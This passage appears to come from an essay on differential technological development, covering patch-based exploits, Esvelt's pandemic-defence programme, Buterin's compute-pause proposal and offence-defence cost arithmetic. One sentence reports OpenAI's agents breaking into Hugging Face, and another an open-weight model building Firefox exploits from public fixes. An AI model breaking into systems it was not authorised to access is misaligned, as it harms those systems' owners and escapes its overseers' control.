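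A security fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about 1,000 dollars. So the buffer may matter most in the last step, getting the update onto people's machines, and better tools for finding flaws don't shorten that step.

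In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Buterin's condition is relevant here because a single company decided who would be protected first. Defenders can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026.

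### Slower defences against disease

Few defences against biological threats can be ready in three months, so most proposals concern what to build before an emergency. Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) sets out one such programme.

*Delay* means keeping the tools to start a pandemic scarce for as long as possible, through a treaty against experiments that look for viruses able to cause one, legal liability for those who cause harm, and screening of DNA orders. *Detect* means routinely reading the genetic material in wastewater and other samples and looking for any sequence growing exponentially, so that health officials would notice even an agent nobody had thought of. *Defend* means giving essential workers reliable protective equipment so that food, water and power keep flowing, and also cleaning indoor air and installing lamps that kill germs without harming people. Esvelt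 expected even fast vaccines to come too late to stop a deliberate release.

The three parts depend on one another. Screening orders is the cheapest and quickest, and suppliers can improve it with a software update, as they did after Microsoft's confidential warning, but it only delays people who have to buy from a supplier that checks. Detection saves lives only if people can respond to it. Making and installing enough masks and filters takes years, but the work can begin now because it doesn't require knowing which disease is coming. In the calculation above, such a defence can have a very large W.

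Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026, too recently for anyone to judge what it adds.

### Objections to choosing the order

The same research can often be used to protect people or to harm them. A model that finds software flaws for Mozilla would also find them for criminals, and Anthropic says this is why it is so hard to write safeguards that are both strong and precise. The bird flu experiments also had both protective and dangerous uses. Bostrom recognised the problem in 2002. He considered an advance neutral if it helped offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it first.

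Two things reduce the difficulty without removing it. First, even if attackers and defenders use the same tool, defenders can get it first, and Glasswing was an attempt to arrange that. Second, the later stages of a defence are much less likely to help an attacker than the early ones. Research on how a virus spreads might help an attacker, but a stock of masks, a ventilated school or an installed software update helps hardly anybody to do harm. A funder who can't tell which laboratory results are safe to encourage can still pay for these later measures.

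It is also easy to put a technology on the wrong list. In 2002 Bostrom named superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth promoting because it could help reduce many other risks, though he warned that it had dangers of its own. Many people who share his worries now want to slow it down. Since many of his successors disagree with the inventor of the principle about where to place the most important technology, others should be modest about ranking technologies decades ahead.

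Buterin partly agrees with the complaint that nobody can steer the world's research. He thinks that refusing to advance is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. Critics of his first essay told him that if very capable AI was only a few years away, speeding up good technologies would not be enough and somebody would also have to slow the bad ones. He found this the most compelling objection to the essay. His first answer was legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week.

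Past experience suggests what that much steering might require. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits could be enforced at all partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the best models, but not for running a small copy of an old one.

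Speeding up a defensive technology is politically easier than slowing an offensive one, because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse, since one willing government or foundation is enough to pay for a useful defence. But because the others may benefit too, each may wait for another to pay. This half of differential development is therefore feasible without a world authority, but it will probably get too little money.

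The hardest objection is that attack may be cheaper than defence. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this may always be true of some attacks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom similarly expected a destructive self-copying machine to be easier to develop than a defence against it. He also cited an Australian experiment that accidentally produced a mousepox virus which killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and he saw no guarantee that medicine would always keep pace.

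A society can withstand attacks that cost much less than its responses to them, because it is much richer than its attackers. Suppose an attack costs 10,000 dollars and the response to it costs 10 million. A country that spends 10 billion dollars a year on responses can deal with 1,000 attacks a year, despite paying a thousand times as much as the attackers, but it can't deal with 100,000. The cost ratio therefore matters less when there are few attackers, but with widespread access there may be many.

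### When a head start is enough

If wider access only accelerates known risks, differential development suits the problem well. The outcome depends on whether the remedies arrive in time, and each month sooner that a defence arrives means a month less of exposure. A partial defence also helps. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, a 20-month exposure carries a total risk of about 1.7 per cent, and a defence that stops half the attacks reduces it to about 0.8 per cent.

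If widespread access changes catastrophic risk in kind, a defence has to hold indefinitely against people whom nobody can deter, after older controls have failed, so developing it early is not enough. It can hold only if the offence-defence balance is favourable enough, which no research policy can bring about by itself.

Defences must be able to limit the damage from an attack that succeeds, because prevention alone will eventually fail if enough people try. Their cost must also not rise in step with the number of attackers. Cleaning the air through ventilation meets this condition, because a system costs the same whether one person or a thousand try to start an epidemic, but developing a separate vaccine for each new disease does not. Finally, defenders must keep their advantage as both sides' tools improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest they can if the number of gaps in the defences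 is fixed, but attackers in biology may be able to open new ones.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that meets these conditions. Filters already slow the spread of disease, and enough people put on a mask when a detector warns them or stay at home when they test positive. As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people take precautions that cut the infections they cause by 70 per cent, the average falls to 0.87. An outbreak dies out when the average is below one. Each case brought in from outside would lead to about eight cases in all, so even 1,000 such cases would lead to around 8,000 and no pandemic. Widespread access would then make attacks more frequent without making any of them catastrophic.

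The result depends on the disease. If each infected person would normally infect ten others, the same measures would reduce that number only to 2.9, and the outbreak would keep growing. Stopping it would take much better filters and masks, or many more people using them. Refitting a country's buildings could take decades, far longer than any adaptation buffer measured so far, so the work would have to begin before anyone knew whether the danger was new in kind. Cleaner air would also reduce ordinary influenza, which makes it easier to justify starting on the basis of a forecast that might be wrong.
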